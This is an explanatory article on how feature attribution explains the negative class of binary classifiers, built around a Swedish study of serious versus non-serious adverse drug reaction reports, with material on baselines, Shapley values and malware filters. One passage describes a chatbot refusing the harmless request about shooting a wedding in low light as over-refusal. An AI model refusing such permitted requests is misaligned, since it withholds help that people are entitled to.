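# Explaining the negative class: non-serious cases, absent features and neutral baselines in feature attribution

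## Binary classifiers, attributions and the question about the non-serious class

A binary classifier is a model that sorts cases into two classes, such as fraudulent and legitimate payments, or scans with and without a tumour. People usually build one to find cases of one class, called the positive class; the other is the negative class. Feature attribution methods explain a model's output for a particular case by giving each feature of the input (a word, a pixel, a laboratory value) a signed share of that output. They measure these shares from a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of the features. This is fairly intuitive for the positive class, since an explanation can point to the tumour. It is much less obvious what an explanation should point to in a scan without one.

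### Serious and non-serious reports

The Swedish Medical Products Agency collects reports of suspected side effects from patients and healthcare professionals, and its case workers need to see the serious ones first. The reporting form has a multiple-choice question about outcomes such as death or a hospital stay, and the agency uses the answers, among other things, to set the order of work. Reporters do not always answer the question correctly, so some serious reports wait longer than they should. In *Explainability for NLP in Pharmacovigilance*, Dürlich, Bergman and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that use only the free text of a report to predict whether it describes a serious reaction. NLP is natural language processing, and pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harm. Serious reports are the positive class, and non-serious reports are the negative class.

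"Serious" has a regulatory definition, which goes back to a guideline that the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), a body that aligns drug regulation across regions, settled in 1994. Its text is in the European Medicines Agency's *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995). An adverse event or reaction is serious if, whatever the dose, it meets at least one of five criteria:

- the patient dies;
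- the event threatens the patient's life;
- the patient needs to go into hospital, or to stay there longer;
- the patient has a persistent or significant disability or incapacity afterwards;
- the event is a congenital anomaly or birth defect.

In the guideline, "life-threatening" means that the patient was at risk of death at the time of the event. An event that might have killed the patient in a worse form does not count. The guideline also distinguishes "serious" from "severe", which describes intensity. A severe headache, for example, can be of minor medical significance. Words for how bad something felt are therefore an unreliable guide to the label for a classifier, even though patients are likely to use them often.

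A further clause below the list in the 1994 text calls for medical judgement about important events that meet none of the five criteria but may endanger the patient or may need treatment to prevent one of the listed outcomes. Examples are convulsions that do not lead to a hospital stay and the development of drug dependency. The companion guideline for medicines already on the market, the European Medicines Agency's *Post Approval Safety Data Management* (2004), made this clause a sixth item on the list. The current revision, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), in effect since March 2026, keeps it there. Dürlich and colleagues used the original five criteria.

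All of these criteria describe serious reactions, and the guidelines have no matching list for non-serious ones. Non-serious reactions appear chiefly in the reporting rules, under which companies do not normally have to report them on the fast schedule.

Dürlich and colleagues encountered this gap when they manually examined reports that their classifiers had got wrong. For both serious and non-serious predictions, the explanations did not always highlight text relevant to the assessment. Their discussion leaves two questions open. The first is whether non-serious reports form a category with its own salient features or are only reports that lack the serious features. The second is whether explanations should start from "an abstract neutral baseline" or from a contrast with the non-serious class.

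Whether non-serious reports have features of their own affects the choice of baseline. If they have none, a typical non-serious report and a neutral baseline look much the same, since neither contains signs of seriousness. If they do have their own features, a baseline built from these reports brings those features into every comparison. The consequences depend on how attribution methods use a baseline, which takes a little mathematics to explain.

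### From the score to the decision

Many classifiers first compute a single number, the logit $z$, and then turn it into a probability for the positive class:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 to about 0.88 and a logit of −2 to about 0.12. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

Turning a score into a decision requires a threshold. In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021), a model $f$ produces a score, and the decision is 1 if $f(x) > t$ and 0 otherwise. The threshold $t$ is a policy choice. A regulator who worries about missing serious reports can lower it without retraining the model, and some reports will then move from non-serious to serious even though their scores have not changed.

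Attribution methods can explain the logit, the probability or the decision, and the choice can change the sign of the result. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) gives cases in which the same feature of the same input has a positive attribution for the probability and a negative one for the binary decision. The statement "this word counted against seriousness" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which output the method explained.

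### Measuring shares from a baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave the definition that most later work uses. For a model $F$, an input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ and a baseline $x'$, an attribution of $F(x)$ relative to $x'$ is a list of numbers $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$. They included a baseline to represent the absence of a cause, because people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without that cause.

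The gradient at the actual input, which measures how quickly the output changes with small changes to each feature, cannot replace a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues showed why with a one-variable model whose output rises in a straight line from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the feature would get no credit, although it alone took the output from 0 to 1. The same problem arises with a classifier that is already certain after the first mention of a death.

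Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The formula averages the output's sensitivity to feature $i$ along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$, then multiplies that average by the change in feature $i$ between the two points. In the one-variable example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is ½ and the feature changes by 2, so its share is 1, which is the entire change in the output. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 steps are usually enough. For text, the inputs are the numerical vectors that represent words or pieces of words, and adding up the shares gives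 a figure for each word.

That the share came out as exactly the change in output is an instance of completeness:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Completeness is a sanity check, because it guarantees that the attributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. The attributions therefore divide up that difference, not the output at the input alone. Sundararajan and colleagues advised choosing a baseline where the output is close to zero, so that users can ignore the baseline output. With two classes, this works for only one class at a time, because if the probability of "serious" at the baseline is nearly 0, the probability of "non-serious" there is nearly 1.

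*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates how much attributions depend on the baseline. Its example explains the output of the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients give each feature ½. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, they give the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second feature differs between the baseline and the input. Both answers are correct, since they explain the same output relative to different baselines.

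### Shapley values and expected gradients

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. For attribution, the players are the features. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features and $S$ a subset of them. The value $v(S)$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ have their actual values and all the others have their baseline values. The share of feature $i$ is then

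$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

If we switch the features from their baseline values to their actual values one by one, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is the change in output when that feature is switched, averaged over all orders. The fraction gives the weights for this average. The Shapley values add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so completeness holds here too.

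Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different attributions even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that returns the smaller of two features, at the input $(1, 3)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$. Integrated gradients assign the whole output to the first feature, because it is smaller all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the output equally, because whichever feature is switched last from its baseline value to its input value produces the entire change. They called a preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective.

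There is also more than one way to make a feature absent. Instead of using one baseline value, a Shapley method can average over values from a set of background cases. It can also average over cases that resemble the input on the features in $S$, so if a report keeps the word "ambulance", the average would mostly be over reports that also mention hospitals. Sarpong and Commey point out that these two averages agree in general only when the features are independent, which words in a medical report are not.

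A single baseline has an awkward side effect, which Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, described for images. If the baseline is an all-black picture, black pixels in the input can never get any credit, because the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero for them. Their alternative, expected gradients, averages integrated gradients over many real cases $x'$, which they draw from a data distribution $D$:

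$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over randomly chosen reference cases and randomly chosen points on the line from each reference to the input. Software libraries often list the method as Gradient SHAP. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) notes that the attributions now sum to the output at the input minus the average output over the references, and that the method reduces to integrated gradients if all the references are the same case. Choosing a baseline now means deciding which cases belong in the reference population $D$.

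### Reversing the sign

So far $F$ has been the output for the positive class. For a binary classifier, getting the attributions for the negative class takes almost no work. Write $F_1$ for the probability of "serious" and $F_0$ for the probability of "non-serious". They sum to 1, so $F_0 = 1 - F_1$. The constant 1 has no gradient, which means that every gradient of $F_0$ is the gradient of $F_1$ with a minus sign in front, and therefore

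$$\mathrm{IG}_i(F_0) = -\,\mathrm{IG}_i(F_1)$$

for every feature. Averaging over references does not change this, so it holds for expected gradients as well. For Shapley values the argument runs through $v$: each $v(S)$ becomes $1 - v(S)$, the 1 cancels in the difference, and the sign flips. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) has a short proof along these lines for classifiers that output only 0 or 1, and *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) uses the same identity. A classifier with a single logit behaves the same way, because the log-odds of "non-serious" are minus the log-odds of "serious". *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier* (2023) notes this for one simple type of model: swap the two classes and each contribution keeps its size and changes its sign.

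Attributions for the two classes need not mirror each other, however, when they are computed separately for each class's raw logit. Many text classifiers compute one logit per class and convert the two into probabilities that depend only on the difference between them. A word can raise both logits by the same amount, which gives it a positive share for both "serious" and "non-serious" but does not change the probabilities. A positive share in the raw non-serious logit is therefore weak evidence that the word marks a non-serious report. It is safer to explain the difference between the logits, or the probability, because the attributions for the two classes are then exact mirror images.

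Dürlich and colleagues relied on this symmetry and computed all their attributions for the serious class. Arithmetically, the negative class needs no separate calculation, because the explanation of a non-serious prediction is the serious one with its signs reversed. But this is true of every classifier with such an output, whatever it has learned. The symmetry therefore can't show whether a model recognises non-serious reports by their own typical wording or only detects signs of a serious outcome and treats everything else as non-serious.

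It also leaves the baseline where it was. Suppose that a classifier depends on one feature only, whether a report contains the word "hospital". With the word, the probability of "serious" is 0.9; without it, 0.1. Now take a report without the word, which the classifier considers non-serious with a probability of 0.9. As there is only one feature, completeness fixes its share under any of the methods above:

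| Baseline | Probability of "serious" at the baseline | Share for "serious" | Share for "non-serious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report without "hospital" | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| A report with "hospital" | 0.9 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Many reports, a quarter of them with "hospital" | 0.3 on average | −0.2 | +0.2 |

In every row, the two right-hand columns necessarily have the same values with opposite signs. Yet the missing word gets full credit for the non-serious prediction in one row and none in another, a difference that reversing signs can't explain because zero stays zero. This classifier was built to identify non-serious reports only by the absence of a single word, so even the +0.8 does not show that the class has features of its own.

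How people display attributions can hide the problem further. According to *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025), it is unclear whether a negative value is evidence against a class or just information relevant to it, and the answer may vary by method. The paper compares leaving the values as they are, setting the negative ones to zero, and dropping the signs. Setting negative values to zero in an explanation of "serious" deletes the words that an explanation of "non-serious" would have shown. Dropping the signs makes the explanations for the two classes identical.

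In the Swedish study, the baseline for integrated gradients was a row of placeholder tokens as long as the report. The references for expected gradients were the whole development set of 1,107 serious and 1,890 non-serious reports. Reversing the signs of either set of attributions gives explanations of "non-serious", but these are still measured from placeholders in one case and from a mixture of both classes in the other. At the end, Dürlich and colleagues raised the option of a contrast with non-serious reports alone, which would require recomputing the attributions from different references.

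## Three ways a class can be negative

A contrast with non-serious reports can only add something to an explanation if these reports share more than the lack of a serious outcome. Whether they do depends on the sense in which they are negative. There are three senses, and they are easy to confuse:

- A complement class contains whatever fails the criteria of the positive class. Its definition names no property of its own members.
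- A default class is what people or systems assume until they have evidence for the positive class. A case can end up in it simply because nobody looked.
- A class with its own marks has members that an observer can recognise by their features. A common mole, for example, is usually small and round, with an even colour and a clear edge.

A class can be negative because it is defined as the complement of another class, because people assign cases to it by default when evidence is missing, or because its members lack distinguishing features. These concern different things, so one class can be negative in all three ways.

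A feature is not a mark just because most members have it. Nearly all non-serious reports contain the word "and", but so do the serious ones. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, use a definition that takes care of this. A word is indicative of class 0 if it occurs more often in texts of class 0 than in texts of class 1:

$$P(\text{word} \mid \text{class } 0) > P(\text{word} \mid \text{class } 1)$$

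By this standard, a complement class can easily have marks. If "itchy" appears in 30% of non-serious reports and 10% of serious ones, it marks the non-serious class, even though itching is not one of the seriousness criteria.

### One criterion or all five

Let $C_1$ to $C_5$ stand for the five seriousness criteria. A reaction is serious ($S$) if any of them holds, and non-serious if all of them fail:

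$$S = C_1 \lor C_2 \lor C_3 \lor C_4 \lor C_5$$

$$\neg S = \neg C_1 \land \neg C_2 \land \neg C_3 \land \neg C_4 \land \neg C_5$$

The symbols $\lor$, $\land$ and $\neg$ mean "or", "and" and "not". An assessor who finds one criterion that holds can stop, because the reaction is serious. To establish that a reaction is non-serious, the assessor has to check all five criteria. Establishing that a report with three reactions is non-serious takes fifteen checks, because a single serious reaction makes the whole report serious.

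The negative answer is also harder to be sure of. Suppose that, for each of the five criteria, an assessor is 98% sure it fails, and that the five judgements are independent. The probability that all five fail is then $0.98^5$, or about 90%. An assessor who is 98% sure that one criterion holds is at least 98% sure that the reaction is serious.

A reaction is serious if it meets at least one of five criteria. Each criterion can hold or fail, which gives 32 combinations, of which 31 are serious and only one is non-serious. Non-serious reactions are therefore the more uniform class in terms of the criteria. Their texts, however, can describe anything from a sore arm to a strange taste in the mouth, and the only thing all non-serious reactions share is that they meet none of the five criteria.

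Research datasets follow the same pattern. *BioDEX* (2023), a dataset for extracting drug safety reports from medical papers, gives an event the value 1 if it led to death, a hospital stay or another serious outcome, and 2 if none of these occurred. For *LiSA*, a tool that searches the medical literature for serious side effects, medical reviewers sorted 7,776 sentences into "serious", "important medical event" and "none".

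### Failed or not mentioned

The rule assumes that somebody knows whether each criterion holds. Free text often leaves this open. "I was not admitted to hospital" rules out a hospital stay, whereas a report that never mentions a hospital might come from a patient who stayed in one. Complement classes and default classes differ in how they treat such a report:

| What is known about the five criteria | Result if non-serious is a complement class | Result if non-serious is the default |
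|---|---|---|
| At least one holds | Serious | Serious |
| All five fail | Non-serious | Non-serious |
| None is known to hold, at least one is unknown | Undecided | Non-serious |

The international format for sending safety reports electronically can record this difference. According to ICH's *ICSR Implementation Guide* (2013), a yes-or-no field in an individual case safety report (ICSR) can generally hold "true", "false" or one of a set of codes for special situations. One code marks information that was requested but not obtained, and another marks information that nobody requested. ICH's *E2B(R3) Questions and Answers* discusses another code, which means that the reader can infer nothing. Not every field accepts every code. Even "false" can be misread. One field records whether a healthcare professional confirmed an event that a layperson reported, and ICH warns that "false" there does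 not mean that the event did not happen.

These distinctions are easy to lose later on. *Comparative post-marketing reporting signals of elagolix and myfembree in endometriosis* uses reports from FAERS, the US Food and Drug Administration's side-effect database. It counts a report as serious if it has at least one code for a serious outcome, and as non-serious otherwise. A missing code can mean that nothing serious happened or that nobody recorded it.

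The Swedish agency's order of work has a similar effect. According to *BERT based natural language processing for triage of adverse drug reaction reports*, a report that nobody labelled as serious gets no priority, so non-serious is the default until an assessor reads the text. Assessors can then change the label to serious, but Dürlich and colleagues cite a European guideline under which they should not downgrade a report that the reporter marked as serious, even if they find nothing in it that meets the criteria. The training labels therefore depend partly on which box the reporter ticked, not only on the five criteria.

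The absence of any mention of a hospital stay can still be good evidence that there was none. Suppose that 20% of reactions lead to a hospital stay and that 95% of the reports on those reactions mention it. Then only about 1% of the reports that mention no hospital stay concern a patient who had one. If reporters mention the stay only half of the time, the figure rises to 11%. How much a classifier can conclude from a missing word therefore depends on reporters' habits, which the definition of seriousness doesn't cover.

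### Slides and patches

Machine learning has a name for problems with this kind of "any or all" rule. In multiple-instance learning, the training labels belong to whole collections of items, called bags, and the individual items have no labels. A pathologist may record that a tissue slide contains cancer without marking where. A program then cuts the slide into many small patches and has to learn which of them matter. If $y_i$ is the unknown label of patch $i$, the label $Y$ of the slide follows what the survey *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016) calls the standard assumption:

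$$Y = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } y_i = +1 \text{ for at least one } i \\ -1 & \text{if } y_i = -1 \text{ for all } i \end{cases}$$

*Robust Multi-instance Learning with Stable Instances* (2019) writes the same rule as a Boolean "or", which is also the form of the seriousness definition. Most algorithms score every item and use the highest as the bag's score. The survey also discusses problems that need more than one positive item, such as detecting a traffic jam, where a single car is not enough.

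A negative label means that every patch on the slide is negative, while a positive label means only that at least one patch is positive. Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, conclude that swapping the labels makes no sense in such a problem, although it is harmless in ordinary classification. A binary classifier's attributions don't reveal this difference, because swapping the classes only reverses their signs.

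Healthy tissue belongs to what Raff and Holt call the null class, whose items should not count towards a negative label. A slide with a lot of healthy tissue is therefore no more negative than one with a little. This is the strictest version of the idea that a negative class is merely an absence.

### Some hard examples

Normal anatomy is typical of normal brain scans, and radiologists know what it looks like, but it doesn't mark the class very well because a scan with a small tumour shows almost all of the same anatomy. A normal scan differs in that its anatomy is normal everywhere, so the condition that every part must pass applies here too.

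Benign skin lesions are different, since a doctor can often recognise what they are. A seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth common in older people, tends to have a waxy surface and look as if it were stuck onto the skin. Recognising one is direct evidence against melanoma. But the benign class also includes moles and small red growths of blood vessels, which look nothing like a keratosis. The class as a whole is a complement class made up of several kinds of lesion, each with its own marks. Some of these marks are just the absence of signs of melanoma. For example, a round, evenly coloured mole lacks the asymmetry and varied colour that doctors look for.

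An inoffensive comment on a website is closer to a pure default, because a moderator needs no reason to leave it up. Words of thanks may well be more common in inoffensive comments, but they would be a poor explanation of why a comment is not an attack, because people can thank and insult someone in the same sentence.

The hardest case is a harmless request to a chatbot that contains an alarming word, such as "How do I shoot a wedding in low light?" A chatbot that refuses this request because it resembles a harmful one is over-refusing. Harmless requests are a complement class, but a lack of alarming words cannot explain why this one is harmless, since it contains "shoot". The words "wedding" and "low light" explain it, because they make clear that "shoot" refers to photography. They matter here because they counter the alarming word, even if they are uncommon in harmless requests generally.

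Reports of side effects can work the same way. If a patient writes "my neighbour drove me to the hospital, but they sent me home after ten minutes", the second half of the sentence is evidence against a hospital stay. An explanation that mentioned only missing signs of seriousness would leave out the most useful part of this report. It would leave out much less if the report were just "sore arm for two days".

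### Building the default into the model

Some researchers have designed models around the idea that the negative class is a default. In *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018) wanted a model that highlights the personal attacks in a Wikipedia comment, and highlights little or nothing if there are none. One part of their model selects words from the comment, and the other sees only these words and predicts how far the comment is an attack. The selected words serve as the explanation, which researchers call a rationale.

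If the first part selects nothing, the logit is the bias $b$, a constant in the output layer. With the usual starting values, the prediction is about 0.5. Carton and colleagues set $b$ to −2.94, which gives 0.05, so that an empty rationale means "probably no attack". The model is trained to reduce its squared error. For a comment with a true value of 0, an empty rationale has an error of 0.25 if the default is 0.5, but 0.0025 if the default is 0.05. With the higher default, the model can reduce its error by highlighting words in harmless comments.

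Carton and colleagues asked 40 students to highlight the attacks in a sample of comments, and compared the model's rationales with the majority view for each word. The new bias modestly raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, from 0.44 to 0.49. Precision rose from 0.38 to 0.48, recall fell from 0.52 to 0.49, and the accuracy of the predictions stayed at 0.95. A further change, which discouraged the model from leaving any attacks out of the rationale, brought F1 to 0.53. The students averaged an F1 of 0.55 when each was compared with the majority of the others. In theory the model should have learned a suitable bias by itself, but the starting value still made a difference late in training.

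Carton and colleagues interpret this result to mean that an explanation of "why" is really an explanation of "why not", because it distinguishes a case from an alternative. They think it helps to choose that alternative explicitly, but acknowledge that some tasks have no natural default. In beer reviews, their example, an empty explanation gives no reason to expect either a good or a bad rating.

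### Removing evidence for the negative class

Security researchers have gone further and prevented models from using any evidence for the negative class. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, did this for malware and spam by forbidding negative weights. The simplest case is a model that adds up weights $w$ for the features $x$ of a file, adds a bias $b$, and flags the file if the result is at least 0. If no weight or feature value is negative, the sum $w^\top x$ cannot fall below 0. The bias then has to be negative, because otherwise the model would flag everything. The rule becomes

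$$\text{flag the file if } w^\top x \geq |b|$$

A file without any features is benign by default, and adding a feature can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. Features typical of benign files still help set the bias during training, but their weights go to 0.

The benefit is that harmless content can no longer outweigh malicious content, which made the models much harder to fool. The cost is a loss of accuracy under normal conditions:

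| Task | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, non-negative model | Recall, ordinary model | Recall, non-negative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, neural network on raw bytes | 94.1% | 89.4% | 0.972 | 0.888 |
| Malware, short byte sequences | 95.5% | 91.1% | 0.987 | 0.885 |
| Spam, 2006 emails | 96.5% | 82.6% | 0.993 | 0.820 |
| Spam, 2007 emails | 99.7% | 93.6% | 0.999 | 0.940 |

For malware, the models lost mostly recall. The neural network's precision fell only from 0.913 to 0.908. Fleshman and colleagues explain that the model now classifies some malicious files as benign because it has too little information about them.

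The lost accuracy also roughly indicates how much the ordinary models relied on evidence for the negative class. The loss was almost 14 percentage points on the 2006 emails, so legitimate emails probably had quite useful distinguishing features, even though "legitimate" is the natural default for an email. The estimate is rough because negative weights have other uses, such as correcting for two signs of spam that usually occur together and would otherwise count twice.

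Even the non-negative network's baseline was not quite neutral. The network pads short files with a special value that should carry no information. Fleshman and colleagues found that it treated this padding as a slight sign of malware, most likely because the malicious files in the training data were shorter on average.

Later work also restricted negative weights, with varying strictness. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018) notes that a strict ban on negative weights amounts to learning a monotonic Boolean function, in which adding a feature can never turn a positive decision into a negative one. It then tries softer restrictions to recover accuracy. *Mal2GCN* (2021), a detector that examines which functions in a program call each other, keeps the strict ban by resetting all negative weights to zero after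 each round of training.

The seriousness definition is also monotonic, since meeting another criterion never makes a reaction non-serious. Ordinary language is not monotonic, and a model that adds up non-negative weights for single words cannot use "not" to lower the score of "not admitted to hospital". A ban on negative weights would therefore suit a classifier that takes the five criteria as input much better than one that takes the text of the reports.

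### Looking for evidence on both sides

Chang and colleagues assumed the opposite, that a text can contain evidence for both classes, like the pros and cons in a product review. Their method produces class-wise rationales, which are separate selections of words supporting each class, whichever class the text belongs to.

For class 0, the method trains two generators and a discriminator in a game. The first generator selects words from class 0 texts. The second selects words from class 1 texts and is trained to make its selections look as if they came from class 0. The discriminator is trained to tell the two apart, and the first generator is trained to help it. Common words such as "and" don't help, because the second generator can select them just as often as the first. But the second generator can only select words that appear in its texts. In the example above, if class 0 is the non-serious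 class, the first generator can select "itchy" in 30% of its texts and the second in at most 10%. The first generator therefore does best by choosing words that are much more common in class 0, and the second does best by choosing the same words wherever it can. A second game with the classes swapped produces the rationales for class 1.

Chang and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews in which fixed rules had identified the pros and cons. For book reviews, 69% of the words selected for the actual class were in the right passages, compared with 55% for an older method that makes a single selection per text. For the opposite class, 72% of the selected words were in the right passages. A rival method that explains an already trained classifier scored 70% and found more of the relevant words, but it highlighted nearly twice as much text.

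A method like this has no good way to report a lack of evidence. It looks for words that support whatever class the user names, and training pushes the share of selected words towards a preset level. The effect shows in hotel reviews about cleanliness, which are often short and clearly good or bad. The words selected for the opposite class led readers to guess the wrong sentiment 69% of the time, but those words often came from remarks about other aspects of the hotel.

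Class-wise rationales suit reviews because good and bad reviews each have their own vocabulary. A default suits comments, where most of the useful evidence points to an attack. Non-serious reports fall between the two. A class-wise rationale could pick out the right words in the report about the patient whom the hospital sent home, but it would probably select something arbitrary in the one about the two-day sore arm.

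### The argument from absence

The idea that a non-serious prediction needs no explanation of its own can be written as an argument:

1. A report is non-serious if and only if it meets none of the seriousness criteria.
2. Membership in the non-serious class therefore depends only on what a report lacks.
3. A classifier trained on these labels works in the same way. It predicts "non-serious" only because it has found no signs of seriousness.
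4. An explanation names the features that led the classifier to its prediction.
5. An explanation of a non-serious prediction therefore has nothing to name.

Premise 1 is true of the regulatory definition and roughly true of the Swedish labels. Premise 2 follows from it if "what a report lacks" means serious outcomes, but a classifier receives only words as input, and "they sent me home" is present in the text. The conclusion also depends on the doubtful assumption that an explanation cannot refer to a missing feature.

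Premise 3 is the weakest step because it infers what a model uses from how the label is defined. Training rewards any feature that helps to predict the label, whether or not the definition mentions it. Raff and Holt demonstrated this with artificial data for multiple-instance learning. Their training data contained a genuine signal that followed the standard assumption and an easier signal that violated it. In the test data, they changed the easier signal in a way that would not affect a model that follows the assumption. A model failed if it did better than chance on data like the training data but worse than chance on the test data.

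All five of the widely used deep learning models they examined failed at least one such test. The models could learn to predict "positive" unless an item counted against it, even though no item is supposed to. An older and simpler network, which takes the highest score of any item, passed the basic test. The result shows that a model can learn distinguishing features for a negative class that by definition has none, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real slides, because the data was designed to elicit the error.

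The reverse also happens when the spam filters with non-negative weights ignore marks that legitimate emails do have. Premise 3 can be safely assumed only for models designed to enforce it. The Swedish classifiers had no such constraint, and Dürlich and colleagues found that they often used headings from the reporting form as evidence for "non-serious".

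## What trained classifiers learn about the negative class

The headings appear in the reports because the agency's reporting form has several free-text fields, and its database joins the answers into one text, keeping each field's title as a heading. The headings have no bearing on what happened to the patient, so a classifier that counts one as evidence for "non-serious" has learned a pattern from its training data that is not part of the definition of seriousness.

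### The triage task and its classifiers

*BERT based natural language processing for triage of adverse drug reaction reports* introduced the task. A classifier receives the free-text description and the reporter's list of side effects, but not the fields about the medicine or the patient, because these could bias it. If it flags a report that the reporter did not mark as serious, an assessor can read that report sooner.

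Dürlich and colleagues trained four classifiers for this task on 11,988 reports from 2017 to 2020, of which 4,450 were serious. Each classifier started from a language model, a network that had already learned the general patterns of Swedish from large amounts of text. They then tested the classifiers on 3,443 reports from 2021:

| Language model | Type of text it had learned from | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity | F1 |
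|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KB-BERT | General | 0.819 | 0.583 | 0.940 | 0.686 |
| SweDeClin-BERT | General, then clinical records | 0.813 | 0.512 | 0.967 | 0.650 |
| AER-BERT | General, then older side-effect reports | 0.830 | 0.612 | 0.943 | 0.710 |
| GPT-SW3 | General | 0.822 | 0.653 | 0.909 | 0.714 |

Recall is the share of serious reports that a classifier finds. Specificity is the share of non-serious reports that it correctly classifies as non-serious.

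All four classifiers have much higher specificity than recall, but this doesn't mean that they have learned what a non-serious report looks like. A program that labels every report non-serious has a specificity of 1 and, on this test set, an accuracy of 66%. The scores also imply that between 16% and 21% of the reports the classifiers called non-serious were labelled "serious", so their negative predictions are less reliable than the specificity might suggest.

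Part of the problem is that the text does not always contain enough information. In *BERT based natural language processing for triage of adverse drug reaction reports*, two experienced assessors classified 200 reports from the same text the models received. Each missed about a quarter of the reports labelled serious (recall 0.74 and 0.77), and their specificity was 0.85 and 0.79. The best model in that study, an earlier classifier based on AER-BERT, had a recall of 0.66 and a specificity of 0.90 on the same reports.

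### Signs of seriousness

Dürlich and colleagues explained the classifiers' predictions for the 2,997 development reports, which also served as the references for expected gradients. For integrated gradients, the placeholders in the baseline were mask tokens or, with GPT-SW3, unknown-word tokens. They added up the attributions for the pieces of each word and combined the results across reports. This gave each of the roughly 17,600 words in the vocabulary one score per classifier and method.

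They compared the classifiers with Kendall's τ, which measures how far two rankings of the same words agree. It is 1 if the rankings put every pair of words in the same order, −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Under integrated gradients, τ was between 0.22 and 0.34 for any two of the four classifiers, so the two rankings matched on the order of roughly 61% to 67% of the pairs. Under expected gradients, τ was only 0.07 to 0.10.

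The low values under expected gradients probably reflect the method more than the classifiers. Dürlich and colleagues trained ten more versions of the KB-BERT classifier that differed only in their random starting conditions. The average τ between these versions was 0.65 under integrated gradients but 0.17 under expected gradients, so expected gradients produced quite different rankings even for near-identical classifiers.

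The classifiers agreed more on words that assessors consider important. Before there was a classifier, assessors used a list of 47 filter terms to search for serious reports that nobody had marked as serious. The list includes words such as "död" (death) and fragments such as "epilep" and "hallucin", and matches 220 words in the vocabulary. For these words, τ rose to between 0.35 and 0.49 under integrated gradients. It rose less under expected gradients, to 0.22 at most, and stayed near 0 for some pairs.

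The filter terms also had much higher scores than other words. Under integrated gradients, they averaged 0.035 to 0.070, depending on the classifier, compared with 0.001 to 0.010 for other words. Under expected gradients, the averages were 0.042 to 0.100 for filter terms and 0.004 to 0.007 for other words. Before training on the triage task, the same networks scored both groups close to zero, so the classifiers learned the difference from the labels. Words connected with each of the five seriousness criteria also counted towards "serious" in all four classifiers. Death was generally among the most important criteria and birth defects the least, although only four words represented birth defects.

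This is good evidence that the classifiers learned sensible signs of seriousness. We learn little from it about the negative class, because all of these checks start from words that should indicate a serious report. The assessors have no list of filter terms for non-serious reports. Dürlich and colleagues also grouped words by topic, but only the 8,000 words per classifier that counted most towards "serious". The average score of the other words is close to zero, but many of them could still count strongly for one class or the other.

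### Form headings and time words

The evidence about the negative class came from reading individual reports. Dürlich and colleagues chose reports that both SweDeClin-BERT and GPT-SW3 had misclassified, and looked for words whose attributions differed most between correct and incorrect predictions. They then read about 130 reports per classifier together with the integrated gradients explanations. Most of the chosen words turned out to have no systematic effect, but phrases from the form kept appearing as evidence for "non-serious". They therefore examined these phrases across the whole development set:

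| Phrase from the form | Occurrences in the training reports | Share in consumers' reports | Usual direction of its attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "first reaction after medication" | 5,173 | 99.7% | Non-serious |
| "reaction not treated" | 3,853 | 99.8% | Non-serious |
| "other causes of adverse reaction" | 3,433 | 99.7% | Around zero |
| "additional information" | 2,123 | 99.1% | Around zero |
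| "other information" | 1,903 | 0.1% | Around zero |

"First reaction after medication" introduces the answer to a question about how soon the symptoms began. The phrase appears in about nine out of ten of the 5,607 training reports filed by consumers and in almost no others, so a classifier can usually use it to infer whether a consumer wrote the report.

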